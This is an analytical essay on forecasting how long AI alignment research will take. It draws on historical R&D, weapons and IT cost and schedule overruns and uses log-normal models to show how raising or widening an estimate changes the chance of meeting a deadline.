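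A 2022 follow-up, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses the logarithmic model to challenge casual claims that extra work on one problem achieves a hundred times less than extra work on another. Such a claim needs a special reason, such as the lack of a feasible plan. Pessimists who think that more alignment research is nearly worthless therefore need a reason of this kind. Many would say they have one, because they believe that no existing plan addresses the hard part.

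### Anthropic's three cases

Knowing only that the difficulty of alignment falls within a wide range isn't enough to decide what to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to plan for the whole range instead of relying on one estimate. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides that range into three cases. In the optimistic case, existing methods such as training on human preferences are already largely enough. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

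Anthropic gives no probabilities for the three cases. It aims its research mainly at the intermediate case, where it thinks extra work makes the most difference. Its research has two goals, making AI systems safer and finding better ways to tell how safe they are. If the pessimistic case is true, attempts to make systems safer should keep failing, and better ways to tell how safe they are should help convince others that the failure is real.

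Widening an optimist's estimate can change decisions as much as raising it would. Someone who gives the optimistic case 60%, the intermediate case 30% and the pessimistic case 10% has a median in the optimistic case, but may still need to plan mainly around the 10% chance that the problem can't be solved. Anthropic says that developers should act as though the pessimistic case may hold until they have enough evidence that it doesn't.

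The cases call for conflicting actions. Building more powerful models quickly does little harm if alignment is easy but could be disastrous if it is nearly impossible. Anthropic defends building them by arguing that some problems may appear only in models close to human ability, so safety researchers need access to such models. It also makes money from them, which is a reason to look carefully at how much weight it gives the optimistic case. Anthropic concedes that the pessimistic case might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, developers may not be able to narrow the range before they have to act on it.

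### Too slow, too few tries, or impossible

Pessimists who say humanity won't solve alignment in time mean different things. Some think the work will take a long but finite time. Others think no realistic amount of time is enough without the chance to fail and try again, and a few think alignment is impossible in principle. Evidence that people estimate time badly weakens these claims to very different degrees.

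This argument has the most force against a long but finite estimate. For example, *How hard a problem is alignment?* judges alignment to be harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and concludes that researchers will very likely not finish in time. Every number behind that judgement could be wrong by a large factor. The post also considers whether alignment is more like P versus NP, an unsolved question about which problems computers can solve quickly. It estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on that question in 55 years. They probably need a new idea that few people are qualified to look for. If alignment needs an idea like that, nobody has much basis for saying whether it will come in five years or fifty.

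AI could also speed up the work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year, matching the 10,000 spent so far in about five weeks. If alignment takes at most 10 million researcher-years, the logarithmic model gives one year of this work about a 35% chance of solving it. The calculation generously assumes that the copies would accomplish as much as different people working the same number of years. It also assumes that developers can trust the copies, and making AI systems that trustworthy is already part of the alignment problem. Still, a pessimist who divides the remaining work by the number of human researchers leaves out this possible speedup, so the resulting estimate could be far too long.

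Even a correct estimate of how long alignment will take doesn't settle what happens if AGI arrives sooner. A common argument for doom includes the claim that disaster is highly likely if humanity has less than 20 years to prepare for AGI. As violet hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, that claim rests on several assumptions. If there were five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them held would be about a third. When pessimists criticise an alignment plan by multiplying probabilities, others can apply the same method to the pessimists' arguments.

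The claim about retries is much harder to weaken in this way. *If Anyone Builds It* says that a hundred years with retries would probably be enough and three hundred without them very likely wouldn't, but the argument rests on the kind of evidence researchers can get, not on those numbers. Astronomers gave up the idea that everything goes round the Earth only after Galileo used a telescope to see moons circling Jupiter. On this view, the equivalent observation in alignment would be a superintelligence destroying humanity, which would leave nobody to learn from it.

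In Cotton-Barratt's model, failure so far counts as evidence only if people would have recognised success, and according to the retry argument they would not have. Researchers might spend far more effort than necessary and still not know which of their theories is right, so extra years would help less than the formula implies. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, says that either a time limit with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. Evidence about missed deadlines bears only on the time limit.

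Still, "very likely" is also a forecast of how three centuries of science would go without a decisive experiment, and people have no better record on such questions than on schedules. Someone who is 95% sure that researchers would settle on the wrong theory might reasonably come down to 80%, which raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%. But whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as powerful ones matters more here than anyone's forecasting record. The reader who first objected to Raemon's lesson concluded that if the trouble is having only one try, the most important thing is to find ways to get more.

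Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, expressly denies in *AGI Ruin* that alignment is impossible. He guesses that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work, they could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. If he is right, nearly all the time goes into finding those methods, which is the part people are worst at scheduling.

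Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, does make the stronger claim, arguing that humans cannot keep control of a superintelligent system, however long they work on it. The history of late projects has no bearing on his argument because it isn't a time estimate, just as engineers' poor record with schedules has no bearing on whether a perpetual motion machine can work. Anyone who disagrees with Yampolskiy has to find a false premise or a gap in the reasoning. A proof that nobody can guarantee control forever would rule out safety at all scales, but people might still meet Carlsmith's less demanding standard.

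It is different if someone calls alignment impossible only because nobody has solved it yet. Cotton-Barratt advises estimating the chance that a problem is solvable separately from how hard it would be if solvable. Suppose a forecaster starts out 90% sure that alignment is possible and thinks that, if so, it needs between 100 and 10 million researcher-years. If alignment is possible, the first 10,000 researcher-years would have had about a 40% chance of success, so their failure should lower the forecaster's confidence that it is possible only from 90% to about 84%.

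## How far research and development projects have missed their estimates

Whether past projects support raising an estimate or widening it depends on the typical overrun factor in each set of records and on how much scatter remains after multiplying every estimate by that factor. Most of the records cover weapons, commercial products, software and construction, and none covers alignment.

### Twenty-two weapons

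RAND, an American research institute, advised the US Air Force on which weapons to develop, so it needed to know how far to trust the estimates it received. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared early and late estimates of the average cost of producing one unit for 22 aircraft and missiles. They divided the latest available figure for each by the earliest, which gave factors from 1.0 to 57.6. The mean was 6.5, well above the median of 1.8, because a few missiles had very large factors.

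Part of the increase came from general inflation and smaller orders rather than bad forecasting. The military usually bought fewer units than planned, which made each one more expensive. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for both effects. The mean ratio of cost to first estimate fell to 3.2 in one analysis and 2.4 in the other, and the median was about 1.5 in both. Only five or six of the 22 items rose by at least 200% in the adjusted figures, although Marshall and Meckling conclude that cost increases of 200% to 300% are the rule.

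If the Air Force had multiplied every early estimate by 2.4, the lower of the two means, then on that set of figures 14 of the 22 items would have cost less than the corrected estimate, and one would still have cost nearly three times as much. Multiplying by the median instead would have made half the estimates too high and half too low, but the worst item would have cost more than four times its corrected estimate. The logarithms of the ratios of actual to estimated cost have a standard deviation of about 0.7 in one set and 0.8 in the other, almost as large as the σ of 0.86 in the wider of the two curves used earlier for the 10-month task.

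The weapons record therefore supports both raising estimates and widening them, and Marshall and Meckling say so. They expected large errors in a period of rapid technical change, but thought it needed explaining that so many of the errors went in the same direction. They attributed this mainly to contractors and the military both wanting their proposals approved.

Schedule overruns varied less than cost overruns. All ten systems for which Marshall and Meckling had dates entered service late, by between four months and five years. They took 1.1 to 2.5 times as long as predicted, with a mean and median of 1.5. If the Air Force had multiplied each predicted schedule by 1.5, the systems would have taken between 27% less and 67% more time than the corrected estimates. The standard deviation of the logarithms of these ratios is only about 0.25, so most of the error was a shared bias that one multiplier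 could remove. This is the clearest case in these records for raising estimates. It rests on ten systems that all reached service, though Marshall and Meckling report similar results from studies of many more systems.

The cost figures are a less direct guide to research. They mostly concern the price of making weapons, although Marshall and Meckling say that development costs followed much the same pattern. Most military projects also used cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, so a contractor loses little by promising too low a price. Marshall and Meckling also left out basic research to keep the study manageable, so they cover the development of a jet aircraft but not of the first jet engine. They expressly deny that basic research is more predictable.

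### Estimates in industrial laboratories

A company developing a product to sell has less reason to underbid than a weapons contractor has. Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, studied 144 completed projects from five industrial laboratories, three of them in chemical companies. They took each project's original estimate from its approval form and its actual cost from the accounts.

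In the laboratory with the most accurate forecasts of total cost, the estimates explained only 25% of the variance in actual costs, even after being adjusted by the straight-line formula that fit the actual costs best. Such a formula multiplies every estimate by one number and adds another, which removes any consistent bias, and this one was chosen after the results were known. The remaining 75% of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation 87% as large as that of the actual costs (the square root of 0.75). A manager who ignored the estimates and predicted the laboratory's average cost for every project would have made errors only about 15% larger.

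At Laboratory B, another of the chemical laboratories, a quarter of projects cost 80% of the estimate or less, 38% cost no more than estimated, and 75% cost at most 2.4 times the estimate. A manager with an estimate of $10,000 should therefore allow for a one-in-four chance that the project will cost under $8,000 and a one-in-four chance of over $24,000. If the natural logarithms of the ratios of actual to estimated cost follow a bell curve, these figures imply a median ratio of about 1.3 or 1.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the logarithms. The bias is a little smaller than for the weapons, but the scatter is just as large.

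Meadows and Marquis also checked the staff's forecasts of projects' chances of technical and commercial success. Neither forecast usefully distinguished the projects that succeeded from those that failed. In all three laboratories that had the data, unsuccessful projects overran their budgets by more, on average, than successful ones, so a record that includes only successes would understate overruns.

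The size of the errors depended on the organisation as well as the work. One laboratory moved control of its projects from a central committee to teams organised around products, and the same staff then made significantly better forecasts for roughly comparable projects. An estimate can also affect the result it predicts, because managers use it to decide how many people to assign. Meadows and Marquis describe a computer simulation of a project that needed at least 36 months. When the estimate of the work was wrong by 50%, the project took 58 months.

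### How much novelty adds

Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to sort the 22 weapons by the size of the technical advance each had attempted. On the lower set of adjusted figures, the mean factor was 1.4 for small advances, 1.7 for medium ones and 3.4 for large ones. Factors for the ten weapons in the last group also varied the most, from 0.8 to 7. For three of those ten, the earliest surviving estimate dated from fairly late in the programme, when more was known. Earlier estimates would probably have been less accurate, so the link between novelty and overruns may be stronger than the figures suggest. But experts who knew which programmes had gone badly might have been more likely to call those ambitious.

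The records of Laboratory B also support this. Projects that customers had suggested cost 1.3 times their estimates on average, compared with 2.0 for the marketing department's ideas and 2.2 for the laboratory's own. Meadows and Marquis think that customers mostly asked for changes to existing products while laboratory staff proposed harder problems, but they did not measure difficulty directly.

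RAND later studied pioneer process plants, the first commercial plants to use a new chemical or energy technology. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981), Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers analysed 44 plants and found that three factors explained most of the variation in errors in cost estimates: how far the technology departed from that of earlier plants, how well the planners had defined the project, and how complex the plant was. Correcting estimates for novelty can thus work much better than applying the same correction to every project, but it requires a design detailed enough to compare with earlier ones.

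Planners can also treat a project as new when it isn't. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), a study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, found that projects were three times as likely to run far over budget if the people involved described them as unique. It does not say whether people described them that way before or after the trouble started. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the belief that a project is unique itself leads to poor performance. If so, part of the apparent effect of novelty comes from planners who wrongly think they have nothing to compare their project with.

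Projects that use old technologies can overrun badly too. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compare the costs of 11,011 projects with the estimates made at the final decision to invest. The projects are of 23 types, none of them research. Solar farms cost 1.01 times their estimates on average and roads 1.15 times, while nuclear power plants cost 2.2 times and nuclear waste storage facilities 3.3 times. Hydroelectric dams, an old technology, averaged 1.75 times. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues attribute much of the difference to whether builders can repeat a standard unit, such as a solar cell, or have to design the whole project for one site.

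### The typical software project and the average one

The best-known figure for software overruns is 189%, from the Standish Group's 1994 *CHAOS* report. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), argue that this is probably much too high for a typical project of the time. Other surveys had found average overruns of about a third, and Standish had asked executives for stories of failure, which would have skewed the sample toward bad projects. The figure was also ambiguous, because the report said in one place that projects cost 189% of their original estimates (an overrun factor of 1.89) and in another that they overran by 189% (a factor of 2.89).

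Later work mostly supports the criticism. Budzier and Flyvbjerg say that academic studies of IT projects failed to find the crisis that Standish had described. Their own sample of large public projects fell into three groups. In the "normal" group, which made up only 31% of the sample, the typical project cost exactly what its planners had budgeted and took 24% longer than planned. Another 18% of projects ran more than 25% over budget, and half of these overran by 130% or more. The remaining 51% had their budgets cut, typically by three quarters, so their low spending doesn't show that the original estimates were right.

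An average can hide how much overruns vary between projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% in a sample of 1,471 projects, but one project in six had overrun by 200% on average. Those projects would add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Multiplying every estimate by 1.27 would have made the estimates too high for most of the projects and far too low for the rest.

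*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of this kind, has data from 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, including both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and the mean was 1.8. The highest ratio was about 280, for a small project estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000. That project alone adds 0.06 to the mean.

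The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share their records, and firms with good records may also manage their projects well. The data also leave out projects cancelled before completion, which have no final cost to divide by the estimate. Many of these would have been among the worst.

### Why a few overruns are so large

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that extreme overruns in IT happen because changing one part of a project can force changes in others. If the parts were independent, errors in their cost estimates would largely cancel. In a project with ten equal parts, doubling the cost of one would add only 10% to the total. But if a change in that part forces engineers to redo the other nine, the whole project may cost twice as much.

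They simulated a project of 300 components to test whether dependence between components could produce the largest overruns. About half the components had no others depending on them, but one had 75 and another had 25. The simulation gave a random component a random overrun and passed it on in full to every component that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs, the largest overruns followed roughly the same kind of distribution as in the real data. This shows that dependence could produce such a pattern, but it is weak evidence that dependence did so in real projects, because the simulated pattern fits only projects that cost at least 29 times their estimates, and very few real projects overran by that much.

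The distribution is a power law, a common form of fat tail. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the fitted probability of costing more than *x* times the estimate is (*x*/2)^−1.3. About 40% of these projects therefore cost more than four times their estimates, and about 40% of those cost more than eight times. The proportion stays the same with each further doubling, whereas in a bell curve it would fall quickly towards zero.

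The paper originally said that 26.5% of observations were in this tail, which readers could take to mean a quarter of all IT projects. An *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that the figure is 495 of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Those 495 are 10.6% of all 4,677 projects.

The fitted curve implies that projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. These projects are 10.6% of the total, so they contribute 0.92 to the overall mean of 1.8, or about half. The 8.7 is very uncertain because it depends on the curve's exponent. The paper gives this exponent, which describes the density of projects at each factor, as 2.3, with a standard error of about 0.2 after allowing for uncertainty about where the tail begins. An exponent of 2.55 would give a tail average of 5.6, and one of 2.15 would give 15. At 2 or below, the average would be infinite.

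Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and say that the average cost overrun for IT projects doesn't exist, because part of the tail has an exponent below 2. This is hard to reconcile with their main estimate of 2.3 for the exponent, which implies that an average exists. The exponent falls below 2 only if the fit starts at a factor between about 7 and 19, but whether a distribution has an average depends on the far end of its tail. Real projects also can't spend an infinite amount. A safer conclusion is that a few new disasters could change the average a lot, so past averages are a poor guide to future ones.

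*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, reached the stronger conclusion that the tail for IT projects is too fat for an average to exist. Of the 23 project types studied, only IT had such a tail. Percival's summary, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, gives the exponent as 0.92, on a scale where the earlier study's 2.3 would be 1.3. The two studies disagree about whether an average exists, but both find that extreme cases dominate.

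Two types of project can have the same average overrun even if large overruns are much more common in one of them. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' 2026 comparison, IT projects cost 1.73 times their estimates on average and hydroelectric dams cost 1.75 times theirs, but 37% of the dams ran more than 50% over budget, compared with 18% of the IT projects. Dam planners should expect a substantial overrun and raise their estimates to match. An IT project will more likely finish near budget, with a small chance of an extreme overrun, so its planners mostly need to extend the top of their range.

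Extreme overruns seem to be less common in time than in money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also fitted power laws to the schedules of 962 projects and to the amount of labour in 158. Once a project is in the tail, its chance of at least doubling its overrun factor again is about 40% for cost, 33% for labour and 20% for time. The fitted distribution for time has a finite average and variance. In an earlier study they review, 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as planned on average and nearly seven times as long in the worst case. Estimates of alignment effort in researcher-years may therefore need a longer upper tail than estimates in calendar years.

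### Whether one multiplier will do

The table shows how much the typical factor depends on the work and on what the researchers measured.

| Sample | Median or mean factor | Scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 22 US weapons, production cost after adjustment | Median about 1.5, mean 2.4 to 3.2 | 0.6 to 14.7 |
| 10 of those weapons, time | Median and mean 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Chemical Laboratory B, development cost | Median about 1.3 or 1.4 | Middle half from 0.8 to 2.4 |
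| 1,355 public IT projects, cost | Median 1.0 in the "normal" group | 18% of projects above 1.25, with a median of 2.3 |
| 4,677 IT projects, cost | Median 1.0, mean 1.8 | 11% above 2, highest 280 |
| 106 software projects, time | Mean 2.0 | Highest nearly 7 |
| 300 hydroelectric dams, cost | Mean 1.75 | 37% above 1.5 |
| 196 nuclear power projects, cost | Mean 2.2 | 55% above 1.5 |

No single multiplier can be right for all of these. The mean of a fat-tailed sample is also not a good correction for one project. Multiplying every IT estimate by 1.8, for example, would make more than eight in ten of them too high. The mean is useful for budgeting for many projects at once, but the median is better for a forecaster who wants an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low.

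A factor of about 1.5 is the most defensible starting point for correcting estimates of the time needed to develop something new. The ten weapons support it directly, and it lies between the 1.24 for the "normal" public IT projects and the average of 2 for the 106 software projects. The weapons that attempted large technical advances suggest a factor of 3 or more for an ambitious project, but that figure is for production costs and comes from only ten cases. All these factors apply to estimates made at a similar stage. Marshall and Meckling found that estimates improve as development goes on, so a guess made before anyone has a design probably needs a larger correction than a plan ready for funding.

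Outcomes still vary widely after any of these corrections. With a standard deviation of about 0.8, as for the weapons' costs and Laboratory B, the middle 80% of outcomes would run from roughly a third of the corrected estimate to nearly three times that estimate. The weapons' schedules would give a much narrower range, from about 30% below the corrected estimate to 40% above it. A forecaster who raises an alignment estimate by a factor of 1.5 still has to decide which of these ranges to use. The narrower one comes from ten projects whose engineers already knew roughly what they were building.

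## How each correction changes the chance of finishing in time

The choice of range matters for alignment because the work has a deadline, and a simple model shows how raising and widening each change the chance of meeting it. Suppose that the time needed is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The chance of finishing by the deadline is then

Φ((ln *D* − ln *m*) / *s*).

Here *D* is the number of years until the deadline, *m* is the median number of years the work needs, and *s* is the spread, written σ in the earlier examples. The difference between the natural logarithms, ln *D* − ln *m*, depends only on the ratio of *D* to *m*, so it is the same for a 10-year deadline with a median of 5 as for a 20-year deadline with a median of 10. Dividing by *s* expresses that difference in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below that point.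 *σ-driven project management* (Erik Bernhardsson, 2022) uses the same curve for software. A project estimated at one month sometimes takes half a month and sometimes two, and it has an even chance of finishing within one.

The inputs here are illustrative, since nobody has measured *m* or *s* for alignment. Both examples assume that advanced AI arrives in 10 years and that *s* is 0.7. An optimist's median estimate for the work is 5 years, and a pessimist's is 40. For the optimist, ln 10 − ln 5 is 0.69, and dividing by *s* puts the deadline 0.99 standard deviations above the median, which gives an 84% chance of finishing in time. For the pessimist, the deadline is 1.98 standard deviations below the median, which gives a 2.4% chance.

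| Correction | Optimist (*m* = 5) | Pessimist (*m* = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84% | 2.4% |
| Double the median | 50% | 0.15% |
| Double the spread | 69% | 16% |
| Both | 50% | 7% |

Doubling the median lowers both people's chances of finishing in time. Doubling the spread moves both chances towards 50%, which lowers the optimist's and raises the pessimist's. However much the spread widens, the optimist's chance stays above 50% and the pessimist's stays below it, because widening doesn't change the medians. With both corrections, the optimist's chance is exactly 50%, because the doubled median falls on the deadline and the spread then makes no difference.

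Raising the estimate of effort lowers the optimist's chance of finishing in time by 34 percentage points. It lowers the pessimist's by only about two, from 2.4% to 0.15%, and the pessimist would probably make the same decisions at either probability. Widening the estimate raises the pessimist's chance by nearly 14 points, which could easily change a decision about whether alignment research is worth funding.

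Someone who can't decide whether to believe the optimist or the pessimist might weight them equally, which gives a 43% chance of finishing in time. Doubling both medians lowers that chance to 25%. Doubling both spreads leaves it at about 43%, because the optimist's chance falls by nearly as much as the pessimist's rises. If both ranges are too narrow but only the optimist's estimate is a plan that needs raising, the chance is 33%.

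### When widening outweighs raising

The pessimist's chance rises from 2.4% to 7% when both corrections apply, even though one of them doubles the time needed. Raising by an overrun factor *k* increases the logarithmic distance between the deadline and the median from ln(*m*/*D*) to ln(*m*/*D*) + ln *k*. Widening then divides that distance by a larger spread. The pessimist's chance goes up if the spread grows by a factor of more than

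1 + ln *k* / ln(*m*/*D*).

With a median of 40 years and an overrun factor of 2, the chance of finishing in time rises if the spread grows by a factor of more than 1.5, so doubling the spread is enough. With a median of 20 years, doubling the spread exactly offsets doubling the median. With a median of 12 years, the spread would have to grow 4.8 times just to offset the higher median, because doubling moves the median well past a deadline it had only slightly exceeded. Applying both corrections therefore improves the chance most reliably for people whose original estimates were the most pessimistic.

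The deadline is uncertain too. If its median is 10 years and its logarithm has a spread of 0.7, independent of the time that alignment needs, the combined spread is the square root of 0.7² + 0.7², or 0.99. That alone lowers the optimist's chance from 84% to 76% and raises the pessimist's from 2.4% to 8%. So a forecaster who allows for uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive has already done some of the widening. The effect is smaller if the two times tend to rise and fall together, for example because a slowdown in AI research would delay both. Multiplying the time to advanced AI and the time to align it by the same factor doesn't change the chance of finishing in time, because the formula depends only on the ratio of *D* to *m*.

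### How large the spread should be

A spread of 0.7 is plausible for ordinary projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues got 0.72 when they fitted a log-normal curve to IT projects, although that figure describes costs rather than times and covers only projects that went over budget. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) report tests on the times of individual tasks in several kinds of project. The log-normal was statistically plausible in all of them, sometimes only after a correction for tasks that finished early but were recorded as on time. The standard deviation of task times ranged from 0.37 times the mean to more than twice the mean, with a middle value about equal to the mean. This corresponds to an *s* of 0.36 to about 1.3 or more, with a middle value of 0.83.

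The correction for early finishes matters here because widening an estimate adds probability at both the short and long ends. On one housing project, a large cluster of tasks were reported to have taken exactly as long as estimated. Trietsch and Baker attribute this cluster to people finishing early and reporting that they were on time. Where that happens, early finishes look rarer in project records than they are, and a forecaster who trusts those records will widen too little at the short end.

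There is evidence for roughly doubling the spread. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some unknown quantity, such as a country's population, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. According to a 1977 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, which Kahneman and Tversky cite, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. On a bell curve, a range that misses 25% of the time is half as wide as one that misses 2% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky also found signs that overconfidence was worse on harder questions. People's ranges for the distance between New Delhi and Peking missed 28% of the time, compared with 15% for London and Tel Aviv, although the two distances are nearly equal.

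Weather forecasters did much better. Their ranges for the next day's temperature missed about as often as they should, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to forecasters making the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learning the result. Alignment researchers get no such feedback on how long the whole problem takes. Telling people to widen their ranges does little good, because they have no way of knowing how far. A person who gave something a 2% chance would have to treat it as a 30% chance, which feels like a different kind of event.

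With enough finished projects, a planner can check which correction a set of forecasts needs by looking up, for each project, the chance the forecast gave of finishing within the time the project took. If the forecasts were sound, these chances should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Trietsch and Baker tried this on the total task times of two families of projects, using the standard scheduling method, which treats errors in different tasks as independent. In a family of nine, eight projects would have missed a date meant to give them a 90% chance of finishing. Most of the error was consistent optimism, which calls for raising the estimates.

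For the five projects in the other family, the forecast chances of finishing by the actual completion date were 0.0009, 0.0071, 0.3883, 0.8320 and 0.9968. Two projects finished implausibly early by these forecasts and one implausibly late, so the forecasts were mainly too narrow. When Trietsch and Baker used the other projects in each family as a history, the results became statistically plausible in both families, and the 90% dates would have held for eight of the nine projects in the larger one. The same calculation can therefore support either raising the estimates or widening them, depending on whose forecasts they are.

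### What widening does to expected effort

As with the 10-month task, widening an alignment estimate raises the expected effort even though the median stays the same. The mean of a log-normal distribution is

*m* · exp(*s*²/2),

where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

At *s* = 0.7, the mean is 1.28 times the median, so the optimist should expect 6.4 years on average and the pessimist 51. Doubling the spread to 1.4 makes the mean 2.66 times the median, or 13.3 years for the optimist and 107 for the pessimist. Doubling the median instead would give 12.8 and 102 years. The two corrections therefore have almost the same effect on average effort, even though the optimist has a 69% chance of meeting the deadline with the wider spread and 50% with the doubled median. The average should matter to a funder who has to pay until the job is done, but not to someone who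 only wants to know whether it will be done in 10 years.

This near-equality depends on the starting spread. Doubling a narrow spread of 0.25 adds only about 10% to the mean, while doubling one of 1.4 multiplies the mean by 19, with almost all of the increase coming from a small chance of very long delays. For the pessimist, widening the spread raises both the chance of success within 10 years and the average wait.

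Widening the estimate for each part of a plan can also lengthen the median for the whole plan, because medians, unlike means, can't simply be added. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) simulated seven tasks, each with a median of one week. Three had a spread of 0.5, three had a spread of 1 and one had a spread of 2. The median total was 9.7 weeks, not seven, and the mean was 15.7 weeks, nearly half of which came from the most uncertain task. A researcher who adds up the typical time for each stage of an alignment plan will therefore underestimate the total, even if each stage is as likely to finish early as late.

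Bernhardsson assumed that the tasks were independent. Trietsch and Baker argue that the tasks in a project usually share a common factor, such as a team that works more slowly than its planners assumed. If every stage ran late by the same factor, the median of the total would be the sum of the medians, and the extra weeks would disappear. But the range for the total would be much wider, because savings in one stage would no longer offset delays in another. An alignment plan whose stages all rest on one theory is closer to this case, so dividing it into more stages makes it look more predictable but doesn't narrow the actual range.

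### Moving estimates towards the average

Raising and widening are both ways of adjusting an existing estimate. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy, set out in a 1977 report and published in a journal in 1979, bases the adjustment on how well such estimates predict outcomes. It has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the average and range of its outcomes, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes, and multiplies the estimate's distance from the class average by that correlation. The estimate therefore stays the same if the correlation is 1 and is replaced by the average if it is 0.

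Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. He thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. They convert 80% into a rough correlation of 0.6 by doubling it and subtracting 1, so that guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, gives a correlation of 0. His forecast is 8,000 copies above the average, and 60% of that is 4,800, so the corrected forecast is 8,800.

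For times that vary by large factors, it makes more sense to do this with logarithms. If estimates and outcomes have equal spreads on that scale, the corrected estimate is

class median × (estimate / class median)^ρ,

where ρ is the correlation. Take a class with a median of 10 years and a correlation of 0.5, which is about what the best of the industrial laboratories achieved for costs. An estimate of 2 years becomes about 4.5, and an estimate of 100 years becomes about 32. The standard remedy for bad forecasts can therefore shorten a very long estimate by two thirds.

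Moving each estimate halfway to the class median on a log scale would change the optimist's 5 years to 7.1 and the pessimist's 40 to 20. If their spreads stay at 0.7, their chances of meeting the deadline become 69% and 16%, the same as from doubling the spread. The chances match because the class median equals the deadline in this example, so halving the distance to one also halves the distance to the other. But the pessimist's average time falls from 51 years to 26, whereas doubling the spread increased it to 107.

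The procedure also corrects the range. The spread for a single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of outcomes in its class, or 87% as large when the correlation ρ is 0.5. Even a moderately useful estimate therefore removes only a little of the uncertainty. Suppose the class has a spread of 1.4, and two people estimate 2 years and 100 years, each with a spread of 0.7. Their estimates imply a 99% and a 0.05% chance of meeting the 10-year deadline. Correcting both the estimate and the range, which makes the spread 1.21, changes those chances to 75% and 17%.

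None of this favours short estimates in general. If the class median were 50 years instead of 10, the pessimist's estimate would rise slightly, from 40 to 45, and the optimist's would triple to about 16. The correction also depends on whether the class consists of total times or overrun factors. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that when new products are too different to compare by cost, planners might compare them by the percentage they run over budget. For alignment, a class of total times moves the optimist's and pessimist's estimates closer together. A class of overrun factors with a typical value of 1.5 would multiply both estimates, which makes sense only if the pessimist's 40 years is the kind of plan that overruns.

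Kahneman and Tversky were modest about the procedure, which nobody had systematically evaluated. They also thought that some problems, such as predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia, had few useful comparisons. In *Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg apply the same idea to software, where finished projects are easier to find. They adjust the estimate towards more average productivity when the comparison projects had unusually high or low productivity, and the size of the adjustment depends on how accurate they expect the method to be.

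The 1977 report also includes a warning against just adding a margin to an estimate. Such margins are "rarely adequate" because people stay too close to their original number. An optimist who adds one year to a 5-year estimate as a precaution has probably not corrected enough.

### Other shapes for the distribution

Widening moves both people's chances towards 50% whatever the shape of the curve, provided that it stretches the logarithms of the possible times away from the median. The size of each change depends on the shape, especially for the pessimist, whose chance comes from times far below the median. The table compares the log-normal with two distributions that have thicker tails. The log-logistic has the same median and spread as the log-normal. The log-Cauchy's tails are so thick that its spread isn't defined, so its middle half is matched to the log-normal's instead.

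| Correction to the pessimist's estimate | Log-normal | Log-logistic | Log-Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.4% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Double the median | 0.15% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Double the spread | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| Both | 7% | 6% | 14% |

The optimist's starting chance is between 81% and 86% on all three curves, and doubling the spread lowers it to about 70% on each. The pessimist's starting chance depends much more on the curve, rising from 0.15% with the log-normal to about 50 times that with the thickest tails, so a very low chance from a log-normal model is not a reliable estimate.

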